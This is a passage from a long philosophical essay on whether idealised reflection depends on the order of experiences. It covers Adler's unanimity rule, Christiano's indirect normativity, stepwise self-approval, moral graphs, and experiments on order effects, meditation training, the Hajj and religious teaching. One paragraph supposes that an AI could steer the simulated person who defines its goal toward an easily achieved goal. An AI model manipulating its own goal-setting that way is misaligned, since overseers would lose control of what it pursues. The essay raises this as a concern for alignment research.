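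Adler first considers whether fully informed versions of the same person could disagree. Smith held that a rational desire needs a justification that other people could also recognise as one. Adler shows that this leads to agreement only if the justification may not mention the person's own values. Otherwise, Sarah can favour much higher taxes on the rich because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held, and someone with different parents can give the same kind of reason for the opposite view. Adler thinks it is reasonable to believe that rationality forbids such justifications, but that nothing in the concept of rationality clearly rules them out. Two fully informed versions of Ruth could likewise each appeal to the values her own route gave her.

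Adler then sets conditions on any rule for combining the advisors' rankings.

- If all the advisors prefer one option to another, it is better.
- If they all consider it at least as good, then it is at least as good.
- Each advisor counts equally.
- The comparison between two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

He also supposes that there are at least three options and that the advisors could have any combination of consistent rankings. He proves that only one rule then meets the conditions. Under this rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor considers it at least as good. If two advisors have opposite preferences about a pair of options, the options are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

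The economist Kenneth Arrow proved an impossibility result about combining people's rankings of three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this result. Adler's rule may leave options unranked, so it is consistent with Arrow's result.

Majority voting can also meet the four conditions if the advisors' disagreements are limited in the right way. For example, it does so when there is an odd number of advisors, the options lie along a line, such as from low taxes to high ones, and each advisor likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. But Adler adds that cases should be treated consistently, so that the same pattern of preferences produces the same ranking whatever the options are. Given this condition, if advisors could disagree without limit in even one case for each number of options, the Unanimity Rule applies to every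 case with three or more options.

For Adler, a theory with only one advisor, such as Railton's account of a person's own good, has nothing to combine. But path dependence gives Ruth several idealised selves, and one can apply his rule to them. Six of the ten Ruths prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and six prefer C to B. In each case the other four have the opposite preference. Because the ten disagree about every pair, under the rule none of the three options is better for her than any other, even though the ten could happily have agreed on C by bargaining. If they all think that leaving the money in the bank would be worse than A, B or C, then under the rule it is worse for her.

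Under the Unanimity Rule, the number of seats each route gets doesn't change the answers, whether the split is six and four, four and six, or nine and one. But a single member can create a dispute, so it matters a great deal who gets a seat at all. One deranged Ruth who wanted the money to stay in the bank would leave even that question undecided.

Adler allows that someone might think this rule declares too many options incomparable. That person could drop the condition that only the two options being compared matter, and use the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With two points for first place and one for second, the six-four parliament gives A 12 points, C 10 and B 8. If the seats are reversed, B wins with 12, so the weights of the routes again decide the result.

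She could also take into account how strongly the advisors feel. Adler has no objection to this for well-being, since people say that curing someone's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would. He doubts that the strengths of moral preferences can be compared in this way. It would be odd to say that a new law on factory farms leaves a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic. If he is right, Ruth's selves could compare how much they would gain from living by the sea, but perhaps not how much it matters to each of them whether the money goes to strangers or relatives.

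He counts the advisors equally because, on these theories, their preferences make the moral facts what they are. If the preferences were only evidence of some further fact, he says, some advisors might have special expertise. Muehlhauser and Williamson want a method rather than a definition, so they could give extra seats to the Ruths who are better judges, but they would then have to say what those Ruths are better judges of.

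## Small steps, each approved by the self before it, from 2012

Another remedy for path dependence leaves more of the decision to Ruth than a parliament of possible selves does, since someone has to choose the parliament's members in advance. She takes a modest step, such as a month away from work to think, and the Ruth who comes back from it chooses the next one. Nobody has to describe a perfected Ruth, and she never has to defer to a stranger, because each new self differs only slightly from the one before.

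### A person with time and a powerful computer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) described a form of indirect normativity in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving a machine a goal by describing how someone would work out the right goal, instead of stating it. Christiano's procedure starts with a mathematical model of one actual person's brain and puts that person in an imaginary environment where he has an enormously powerful computer and can think for centuries. The procedure leaves most of the steps to him, and whatever he finally decides on defines the AI's goal.

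*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the plan, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is easy to write down, but nobody could carry out the count. Similarly, the AI would only have to estimate where the centuries of thought lead, without running them, as Yudkowsky's AI estimates what fifty more years would do to Fred.

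CEV lists the directions in which a person should improve. In the 2012 proposal, the programmers choose only the person and his surroundings, and he decides how to proceed. He might sleep for a week, read, or ask the computer how a slightly better-informed version of himself would continue. If he hands the question to that version, he has taken a step he approved beforehand.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He handed the philosophy to an imaginary person because people trying to avert a catastrophe cannot also spend centuries on ethics, but someone in a safe place could. One reader objected that real people might as well try to solve the problem now as leave it to imaginary people on imaginary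 hardware.

Readers discussing the plan online also noticed that something outside could interfere with the person's route. His decision defines the AI's goal, so an AI that could influence him might steer him towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The obvious protection is to let nothing from the AI reach him until he is capable enough to deal with it safely.

Other influences are harder to shut out because they come from the design of the environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. A hungry person thinks less clearly and is less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry also helps people sympathise with others who suffer. A designer could let the simulated person feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. That choice, like the choice of how long to run the simulation, would also be a judgement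 about what matters in moral thinking.

The designers make these choices before the person takes his first step. If Ruth were the person in the model, she would have silence, a computer and unlimited time, but no father to look after and no congregation. This setting suits rationality training much better than religious teaching, which asks her to attend to duties towards people who are there. She could ask the computer to simulate a congregation, but she might be less likely to think of doing so after a year alone.

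He later proposed asking what real people would conclude if they had the space and security to deliberate. After a very long time, they would grade the AI's behaviour from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that nothing morally relevant had happened. He expected this version to be safer and easier to put into practice. It also leaves the designer fewer choices, since real people already have bodies and neighbours. Someone must still decide who deliberates and what protection they get.

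### The case for small steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay doubting that any single idealised self has authority over a person, and a commenter replied with a defence of small steps. The commenter agreed that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness, but thought it a useful rule of thumb. In the commenter's view, people who are fending off disaster or fighting one another are badly placed to work out what is good. They can often imagine versions of themselves without those pressures, and trust those versions more than themselves, including to judge how to improve further.

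The steps have to be small because almost any finished self will approve of itself. Someone who brainwashed Ruth could make her grateful for it. If each self needs the approval of the one before, the brainwashed Ruth qualifies only if some earlier Ruth, still fairly close to the present one, would agree to become her.

Another commenter pointed out that people already do something similar. Someone who is cold, tired and stuck on a philosophical problem should first get warm and sleep. With more money and time, she might organise a conference and fly in experts. At each stage she passes the question to a version of herself who is slightly better placed to answer it. The commenter admitted they had no strong reason why this must lead to better answers.

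The defender of small steps did not expect the method to go far. After a few steps have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, people still face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best. Even the simplest steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and improving can strengthen some at the expense of others. This is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who holds power and therefore who decides the next reform.

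Ruth's month away from work could have this effect. If she spends it in a cottage without a telephone, she will have peace to reason, and her relatives' claims may come to seem weaker. If she spends it at home, her father will want lunch every day and people from the congregation will visit. She could reasonably choose either place to spend a month thinking, but her next step may depend on which she chose.

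### Two approved routes

In the toy model where Ruth must accept a lesson before it can move her, both of her routes pass the test of stepwise approval, because she approves each step before taking it. Yet one route leads towards 1 and the other towards 0.

Smaller steps delay the separation and give her more chances to notice it, but they do not rule it out. Suppose that each lesson moves her only a tenth of the way to one end, instead of halfway. After one training lesson she is at 0.55 and after two she is at 0.595, and at both points she still accepts the religious teacher. After three she is at about 0.64 and refuses him. As with the more open-minded Ruth, one lesson no longer decides the outcome, but a run of lessons from the same teacher still can. If a coin toss decides who teaches her each time, such a run will come sooner or later.

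Stepwise approval can also exclude changes that would do her good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the search for the right values to a walk through hilly country, where a traveller may stop on a low hill and never reach the highest. The highest hill may be so conspicuous that almost every traveller eventually sees it and heads for it, but the post describes this as too uncertain to stake the future on. A traveller who approves only upward steps cannot cross a valley to reach a higher hill. Some people say they learned most from a crisis in which everything they cared about seemed worthless, and few of them would have agreed to it beforehand.

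### Whose approval counts

So far the approval has come from the earlier self. This protects Ruth from a change that she would reject now and welcome only afterwards, but not from a disappointing result. She might ask for another year to think and become so entangled in the arguments that she can no longer decide anything. Requiring the later self's approval would reveal that mistake if she could still recognise it, but requiring only that approval would allow brainwashing.

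Requiring both approvals prevents more failures than requiring only one. Ruth would have to agree to each lesson beforehand and endorse its effect afterwards. Her two routes in the toy model still pass, because she accepts each lesson and is then glad of it.

Also, even if each self approves of the next, the first may not approve of the last. Suppose for the moment that Ruth instead approves of any version of herself within 0.2 of her current position. She can go from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.8, then to 0.95, and each Ruth will approve of the versions just before and after her. But the original Ruth would not approve of the one at 0.95. Giving the original Ruth a veto over every later stage would keep her between 0.3 and 0.7, so the two routes could end no more than 0.4 apart.

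The veto reduces the damage from path dependence by limiting how much Ruth can learn. The original Ruth wanted to become wiser because she did not trust her own judgement about the money, yet she must now use that judgement to decide which changes to allow. She could ask each later self to explain a change before deciding whether to veto it. But an explanation that convinces her has probably changed her too, so the Ruth who approves is no longer quite the original one.

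One commenter on the 2021 essay suggested a looser limit, trusting a wiser version of oneself only while it stays within the range of ordinary human minds. People's ways of judging evolved for creatures like themselves and may fail in a very different mind. This limit would exclude the strangest end points, but it would not rule out either of Ruth's two routes, since many ordinary people are at each end.

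### How mistakes add up

Even if only one route were available, a long series of steps could go wrong. Suppose that each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of being a real improvement. The chance that all 20 steps are improvements is then 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, Ruth would need each step to be about 99.7 per cent reliable.

Dividing the journey into smaller steps helps only if it makes each step sufficiently safer.

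| Number of steps | Chance that each is an improvement | Chance that all are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% |
| 40 | 95% | 13% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 36% |
| 40 | 98.75% | 60% |

If Ruth halves the size of her steps and the risk of each step also halves, she gains nothing, because she takes twice as many. She gains if the risk per step falls by more than half, which is plausible when smaller changes are much easier to inspect. The first row also supports the defender's modest claim, since a few steps to get out of immediate trouble are much safer than a long programme of self-improvement.

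Ruth could easily end up wiser than she began, even though her chance of making no mistakes in 20 steps is only 36 per cent, because she should expect about one mistake and 19 improvements. If later Ruths find and undo half of the mistakes, the chance that none remains after 20 steps rises to about 60 per cent.

Whether they can do so depends on the mistake. If Ruth misreads a charity's accounts, she can still read them correctly next year. If she comes to trust a bad teacher, she may judge the next teacher by what the first one taught her, so her mistakes are no longer independent. The effect of a mistake also depends on how the resulting values are used. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, that an approximate measure tends to stop tracking its object once people pursue the measure itself. Ruth could live well by slightly mistaken values, but an AI that maximised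 them across the world might act very differently from how it should under the correct values.

The calculation also assumes a standard for "real improvement". If Ruth's good is whatever she would want at the end of the process, it is unclear what the 95 per cent would measure when her basic values change. Two routes might consist entirely of improvements and still lead to different values, which making each step more reliable would not prevent.

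### Sending copies ahead

Another proposal in the 2021 comments would let a person investigate a dangerous idea without exposing herself to it. One simulated copy of her, the supervisor, asks many other copies, the explorers, to enter a secure room, then locks it. The explorers pursue the risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor may read it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while denying having come across an idea that corrupts whoever thinks about it. The commenter added that all the copies could live good lives in one simulation, even if the explorers never influenced anything outside it.

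Having several explorers gives some protection. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of recognising that an idea is corrupting. If ten judge independently, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 3 per cent. But they are copies of the same woman and probably share her blind spots, so the real chance could be much closer to 70 per cent, the chance that a single explorer misses it.

A lie detector catches an explorer who knows that something went wrong and hides it, but an explorer whose values have changed may sincerely report that nothing went wrong. If Ruth sent copies to the religious teacher, they might come back at 0.25, deny that they had met anything harmful, and pass. Copies from the rationality training would come back at 0.75 and also pass.

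Even so, by sending copies in both directions, the supervisor would learn, while still at 0.5, that the routes end in different places and that both groups are content. She could not have learned this from stepwise approval alone. Yudkowsky's AI would not make this comparison if it stopped after its first coherent result. The supervisor could then read both groups' reasons, look for a compromise like the clinic, or postpone the decision. She might also find that she approves of every step on each route but dislikes both destinations.

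### Steps that different people call wiser

Ruth's two teachers disagree about what counts as a step forward. If people with different outlooks could agree about this, at least for some steps, she would not have to rely only on her own approval. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) looked for such agreement in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They wanted to turn many people's values into a target for training language models, but left the training for later work.

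Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they first defined values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it concerns something she cherishes.

A chatbot interviewed participants about what an AI should consider when it answers a particular request. It summarised what mattered to each person in that situation on a "values card". Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that context. Each link in the resulting "moral graph" joins two cards and shows which one participants considered wiser in a given context. The values that win these comparisons rank highest, and a model could use them to answer similar requests.

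The cards are more specific than the slogans people usually argue about. One request came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. One side might say "pro-choice", and the other might tell her to follow her religious leader. Klingefjord and colleagues compare these slogans with criteria that participants gave in the interviews. One criterion was whether the answer could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another was whether it could help her find people with more life experience who might give her perspective. A believer could see the point of the first criterion, and someone who rejects religious authority could still see the point of the second.

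Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Many said they understood better afterwards what was important to them. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these participants as experts.

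The last of these results bears most directly on Ruth's problem, because it suggests that people can recognise wisdom gained from experiences they have not had. If that holds more widely, someone who has never belonged to a congregation might see that one of its members has understood something about caring for the dying. This weakens the idea that each route is convincing only to people who have already taken it. But the evidence comes from one country and three requests, and people who share a culture might agree more than people who do not.

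The 89 per cent who considered the graph fair were judging the whole outcome, and people can think an outcome fair without agreeing with it, as a voter might when her candidate loses an election. The figure does not mean that 89 per cent accepted each link, let alone that they would adopt the values at the top. Agreement on a whole chain can also be much lower than agreement on each link. If 90 per cent of people accept each of five links, the share who accept all five could be from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on whether the same people object each time.

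People can also agree on single steps that lead to different end points. Suppose Ruth starts by giving money to whoever asks most insistently. Nearly everyone might agree that it would be wiser to consider whom the money would help most, and also that it would be wiser to consider what she owes the people who raised her. If they split evenly over which of these two values is wiser, the graph has two tops. Ruth can reach either by a step that almost everybody approves, and the graph gives her no reason to prefer one.

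The links also record what people think now. A participant who compares two cards has usually not lived by one value and then moved on to the other, so she is predicting growth she hasn't experienced. If the interview clarified what she cares about, it was a small step of reflection guided by a chatbot, and her satisfaction afterwards is approval by the later self. To test whether the route mattered, one could interview similar people with differently designed chatbots, or vary the order of the comparisons, and see whether the same values ranked highest.

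An AI can still use the links on which people agree. It could help Ruth stop giving to whoever shouts loudest and leave the later choice to her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, similarly concentrates on practical, immediate goals. It presents CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point. Its target is a changing and much messier collection of people and organisations with different aims. This approach is probably enough for an AI advising a parent about a disobedient child. The AI would have to be more careful with Ruth, because recommending a first teacher also looks like help with an immediate goal but could determine which later lessons she is willing to accept.

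## What experiments on people show about order and kind of training, from 2009

Researchers can vary the order in which people meet a few moral questions, or send some people on a course and not others, and compare them afterwards. These experiments last minutes or months, and nobody can give the participants unlimited time, full information and a perfect memory, so the results can't show where idealised reflection would end. But the experiments can test some common assumptions about reflection, for example that careful and well-trained people are not swayed by the order of the cases they consider.

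Ruth can take only one lesson first, so she will never see what the other order would have done to her. Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning several hundred people to the two orders. The groups should start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the order. But this method compares averages. If one order made half of a group kinder to strangers and the other half equally less kind, the average would stay the same even though the order had changed everyone.

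### The order of moral cases

The trolley problem is a set of stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. The doctrine of double effect would justify this judgment because it holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

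In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of such stories to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which story came first. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Sixty-two per cent of those who read Switch first accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first.

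The result about principles matters more for Ruth than the result about stories, because she would carry a principle into later questions, whereas a passing reaction to a boxcar will do her little harm. Marcello had worried in 2008 that small early influences like this could have large later effects.

Three years later, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

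| Story | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Size of the difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.) Order affected Switch the most. People who read it first thought diverting the boxcar was on the good side of neutral, while those who had just judged one of the other stories thought it slightly bad. As a result, only 24 per cent of people who read Switch first gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45 per cent of those who read it second.

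So at least 21% of people would have answered differently about whether the two acts are equally bad if the stories had come in the other order. The true share could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. It could also be just 21%, in which case the order made no difference to most people.

### Whether expertise or reflection removes the effect

Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics, and the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between the groups. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or reported a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two stories equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent.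 Order made a larger difference among the specialists, but this could be due to chance because only 99 of them contributed to the comparison.

Years of philosophy are the closest thing in these experiments to Ruth's rationality training, but they don't test it, since nobody assigned these people to become philosophers. Still, if practice in spotting inconsistencies protected people against the order of cases, one would expect philosophers to show that protection on these examples, which most of them already knew. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, a website for philosophers, reports that later work has confirmed the findings.

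Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of their participants to reflect, made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the story. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, against 49 for the rest, but the order effect was no smaller among them.

Reflection did change people's answers. Only 39 per cent of those who had to reflect rated their two stories equally, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Thinking for longer led people to distinguish more between the cases, whichever they had read first, but it did not make the answers from the two orders converge. The experiment counts against the idea that a little more care is enough to remove the effect of order. It doesn't show what much longer reflection would do, since an extra minute is far less than the year that Yudkowsky imagined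 giving Fred.

Another objection is that some of these shifts are not mistakes. A person who reads Push first may realise that she objects to sacrificing one person for five, and then apply that insight to Switch. A person who reads Switch first has no chance to learn this before answering. On this view, the experiment questions people partway through their reflection, as if one asked Ruth for her view after she had read the charity's audit but before she had seen the newspaper story. But 77 per cent of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem, so it is hard to believe that many of them learned something new in a minute. The explanation is more plausible for the other academics, of whom only 9 per cent knew it. To address the objection, a better test would ask for answers only after people had seen all the cases.

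The question about principles was such a test, because it came after both stories, and in 2015 the earlier result did not reappear. Among philosophers, 59 per cent accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. The other academics moved by seven points in the direction opposite to the one predicted, for which Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation. Only 66 philosophers had taken the questionnaire in conditions close to those of 2012, too few to say whether the first result was wrong or whether the new design had disturbed it. (The new questionnaire put other problems between the boxcars and the principles, for one thing.)

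The kind of case people judged seemed to matter more than the order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32 per cent said that personal harm is better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had judged Push. Judging a different case had changed the philosophers' views on a principle, at least for the next few minutes. The evidence that order alone affects people's principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects their judgements of cases.

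### The same deaths in different words

The 2015 experiment also tested something close to Velleman's objection to Brandt, that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how she represents them. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and both descriptions are accurate.

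On the first such problem they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew about it, including those who called themselves experts on it.

Ruth's case differs because she has to weigh twenty deaths in a district of a hundred thousand against her relatives' needs, not against a gamble. But the experiment supports the general point, because participants who followed Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly would still not have known which wording to use. The wording moved nearly half of the philosophers' votes.

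The participants may have been interpreting the wording sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and may likewise take a stated number of deaths as a minimum. The safe programme would then be better in one version and worse in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also noted that each participant then received a similar problem with the opposite wording. If Mandel's reading alone explained the answers, the wording should have affected the second answers as much as the first, but the second answers moved towards the middle.

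That shift could count for or against path dependence. People who had seen both wordings gave answers that differed less by wording, as a defender of full information would hope. But the shift also suggests that the first wording still influenced them when they read the second. Separating these explanations would require showing people both versions of the same problem, letting them go back and forth, and checking whether the version they saw first still affected their final choice.

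### Nine months of mental training

The ReSource project in Germany tested something much more like one of Ruth's routes to wisdom than a minute spent on a trolley problem. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports its effect on people's willingness to help others. The sample was 332 adults aged 20 to 55, of whom 90 received no training and served as a comparison group.

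The project taught three modules of about three months each. Each began with a three-day retreat and continued with weekly two-hour classes and about half an hour of daily practice. The attention module used breathing meditation and exercises in noticing bodily sensations. In the compassion module, participants practised wishing others well, starting with people they loved and working up to people they found difficult. They also took turns telling a partner about one hard moment and one thing they were grateful for.

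The perspective-taking module was more intellectual. Participants observed and labelled their thoughts, and learned to treat them as mental events rather than as pictures of reality. In one exercise, a participant retold a recent experience from the point of view of one part of her personality, such as her "inner clown", while a partner tried to guess which part it was.

One cohort of 80 people trained in attention, then compassion, then perspective-taking. A second, of 81, trained in attention, then perspective-taking, then compassion. A third, also of 81, trained only in compassion. The 2025 review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* points out that the first two cohorts act as active control groups for each other, since both are always in training.

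Böckler and colleagues measured altruism with several tasks, many of which involved real money. Participants could give part of 50 euros to charity in one task, divide money with a stranger in another, and use up their own keys to help another player reach a treasure in a computer game. The compassion module made people more altruistic, while the attention and perspective-taking modules had no detectable effect. The compassion module's effect was 0.20 standard deviations compared with no change, and 0.30 compared with the group without training. An effect of 0.30 means that the average participant in the module improved more than about 62 per cent of untrained people did.

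This is good evidence that the kind of training matters. Participants became noticeably more generous after three months of practising goodwill, but not after three months of learning to see things from other people's points of view. If Ruth took only one of these modules, the choice could affect how much she gave away. This possibility would matter less to a defender of ideal advisor theory, who can say that a fully wise Ruth would have taken both.

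Böckler and colleagues found no difference in how much people changed during the compassion module between the three cohorts, which took it first, second or last. They also found no difference in how people described themselves. This is the best experimental evidence so far that serious training can have the same effect whatever came before it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the effects are small. By a standard approximation, a comparison between two groups of 80 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.45 standard deviations. The whole effect of the compassion module was 0.20 standard deviations. Even if the module worked twice as well in one order as in the other, the comparison would probably have missed the difference.

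The comparison also covers only changes during the compassion module. Path dependence concerns where people end up after all the lessons, and a later module might strengthen or undo the effects of compassion training. The cohort that took compassion last became significantly more altruistic over the nine months, while the cohort that took compassion before perspective-taking did not. This is weak evidence, because the difference between a significant result in one cohort and a nonsignificant result in the other may be due to chance. But we would expect this pattern if the most recent lesson had the most influence, as it does in the toy model when every lesson moves Ruth.

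The ReSource project varied only part of the order. Both of the longer cohorts began with attention, because the designers thought it was a foundation for the rest, so nobody trained in attention after compassion. Neither the compassion module nor the perspective-taking module taught participants to distrust the other. Ruth's two teachers, by contrast, each undermine the other's authority, which is why order mattered so much in her case. The ReSource result suggests that order matters little when the lessons are compatible, but the project did not test incompatible lessons.

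The participants' descriptions of themselves give a reason to be wary of self-approval. People described themselves as more helpful and generous after every module, and by the end of nine months this change was more than 0.6 standard deviations. It was unrelated to the change in their behaviour in the altruism tasks (the correlation was −0.02). Some of them may have answered as they thought they should. Either way, if each later Ruth were asked whether the training had made her kinder, she would say yes after any of the three modules, including the two that made no measurable difference to what she did.

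### A pilgrimage decided by lottery

Religious teaching is harder to study, because people who seek it differ from people who don't. Pakistan's lottery for places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, gave researchers an unusual chance to get around this problem. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009) compared winners and losers of the lottery for the January 2006 pilgrimage. Nearly 135,000 people entered and 59 per cent won. The research team interviewed 1,605 applicants, all Sunni Muslims in Punjab province, five to eight months after the pilgrimage.

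Of the lottery winners Clingingsmith and colleagues interviewed, 99 per cent had gone to Mecca, but so had 11 per cent of the losers, mostly with private tour operators. Simply comparing winners with losers would therefore understate the pilgrimage's effect. The researchers instead used the lottery result to estimate the effect on people who went only because they won, essentially by dividing the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by 0.88, the difference in the share who went.

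After they returned, the pilgrims prayed and fasted more than people who had not gone, by 0.16 standard deviations on a combined measure. Their attachment to customs that are common in South Asia but not in the rest of the Muslim world, such as wearing amulets, fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Their belief that people of different sects, ethnic groups and religions are equal rose by 0.13, and so did their belief that these groups can live together in harmony. For someone in the middle of the group, a rise of 0.13 standard deviations is a move to about the 55th percentile.

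These shifts are modest, but answers to some questions changed more. The share who said that Osama bin Laden's goals were wrong rose from 6.8 to 13.1 per cent, and the share who thought peace with India was important rose from 91 to 96 per cent. Pilgrims also thought better of women's abilities and were more favourable to girls' education. They did not become more hostile to the West or more eager for religion to govern politics.

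Ruth's example assumes that religious teaching draws her closer to her relatives and congregation and away from strangers. The pilgrimage strengthened people's religion but drew them closer to people of other countries and even other faiths. So a label such as "religious teaching" is a poor guide to how the training will change people's values. A programmer who chose an order of lessons expecting religious teaching to make people more attached to their own community could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

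Clingingsmith and colleagues think the cause was probably contact with Muslims from around the world rather than formal instruction, since pilgrims did not know more about their religion afterwards. Pilgrims who had travelled in smaller groups, and so probably met more outsiders, tended to change more on some measures of tolerance. Pilgrims' opinions of Indonesians, the foreigners they reported seeing most, improved more than their opinions of other foreigners. If so, a secular journey among strangers might have had some of the same effects, and two routes that look very different could lead to similar values because they share an element.

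That would be evidence for convergence, though of a limited kind. Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that the pilgrims' views about women may have moved towards the average view among pilgrims. If so, the same journey might make people from countries with more liberal views more conservative. The pilgrims would be growing more alike because they had influenced one another. As with Ruth and her brother meeting halfway, this does not show that people who reflected apart would have agreed.

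The pilgrimage left some views unchanged. Pilgrims were no more likely to question unequal inheritance for men and women, or to say that a woman may rightly divorce her husband. They changed their minds about matters on which Islam allows different practices, and much less about doctrine and authority in the household. Some, mainly women, also reported lower physical and emotional well-being after the journey. Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that exhaustion and a new awareness of how women live elsewhere may each explain part of this. If the new awareness did play a part, these women felt worse because they understood their situation better, and it isn't obvious whether an advisor who had made the journey should recommend it to them.

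The evidence is what people told interviewers, and some pilgrims may have already held tolerant views but felt able to express them only once they had the standing of someone who had been to Mecca. The interviewers also reached a larger share of winners than of losers (66.5 per cent against 60), but the results hardly changed in a part of the sample where the two rates were nearly equal.

Everyone in the study had applied to go, and the median applicant had saved for more than four years, so they had approved of the step in advance, as defenders of small steps require. Chance determined who went, and going changed what people said they valued half a year later.

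### Seven and a half hours of Protestant teaching

For *Randomizing Religion* (2018), Bryan, Choi and Karlan worked in the Philippines with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant organisation that fights poverty through a network of local pastors. Its course in Christian values and theology consisted of 15 weekly half-hour sessions. Whether a very poor household was invited depended on where it lived, and the people who received the teaching had not spent years saving for it.

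The organisation normally teaches religion alongside health and ways of earning a living, so comparing people who took the whole course with people who took nothing would have mixed the effects of these parts. Bryan and colleagues therefore randomly assigned communities to four groups: the whole course, the religious part alone, the practical part alone, or no course. They could then estimate the effect of the religious part by comparing communities that differed only in whether they were assigned it.

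Six months after the course ended, the researchers had results from 6,276 households. Those invited to the religious teaching were more religious and had higher incomes. They were no more satisfied with their lives, and they ranked themselves lower than before relative to the people around them. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the teaching may have raised incomes by increasing people's grit, but they call this analysis exploratory.

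After 30 months, the difference in how intensely people practised their religion had disappeared. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises such trials, reports that the income gains did not last either. But people in the invited households were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

The change in the strength of people's religion, which one might have expected to matter most, faded, but the change in which church they belonged to lasted. This may not matter if the two churches lead people to value the same things. It could also explain how a short course has long effects. A family that has changed churches hears different sermons, makes different friends and turns to a different pastor in a crisis, so what it learns later may differ long after it has forgotten the course. The trial does not show which of these happened, because it measured income, well-being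 and religious practice, not whom people thought they ought to help.

### First differences and lasting ones

All the experiments compare people after a limited number of lessons, but path dependence matters to theories of the good mainly if the difference remains as reflection continues. The toy model shows why measuring an early difference may not be enough to tell whether it will last. Ruth stands at 0.75 after her first lesson if it was rationality training and at 0.25 if it was religious teaching. These values are the same whether every lesson moves her or only the lessons she accepts do, so a researcher who measured her then could not tell which rule she follows.

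To find out, the researcher could give one group the training and then the teaching, and a second group the teaching and then the training. Both groups would then take another round of the training followed by the teaching.

| Rule | After two lessons, in opposite orders | After two more, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Every lesson moves her | 0.375 and 0.625 (gap 0.25) | 0.344 and 0.406 (gap 0.06) |
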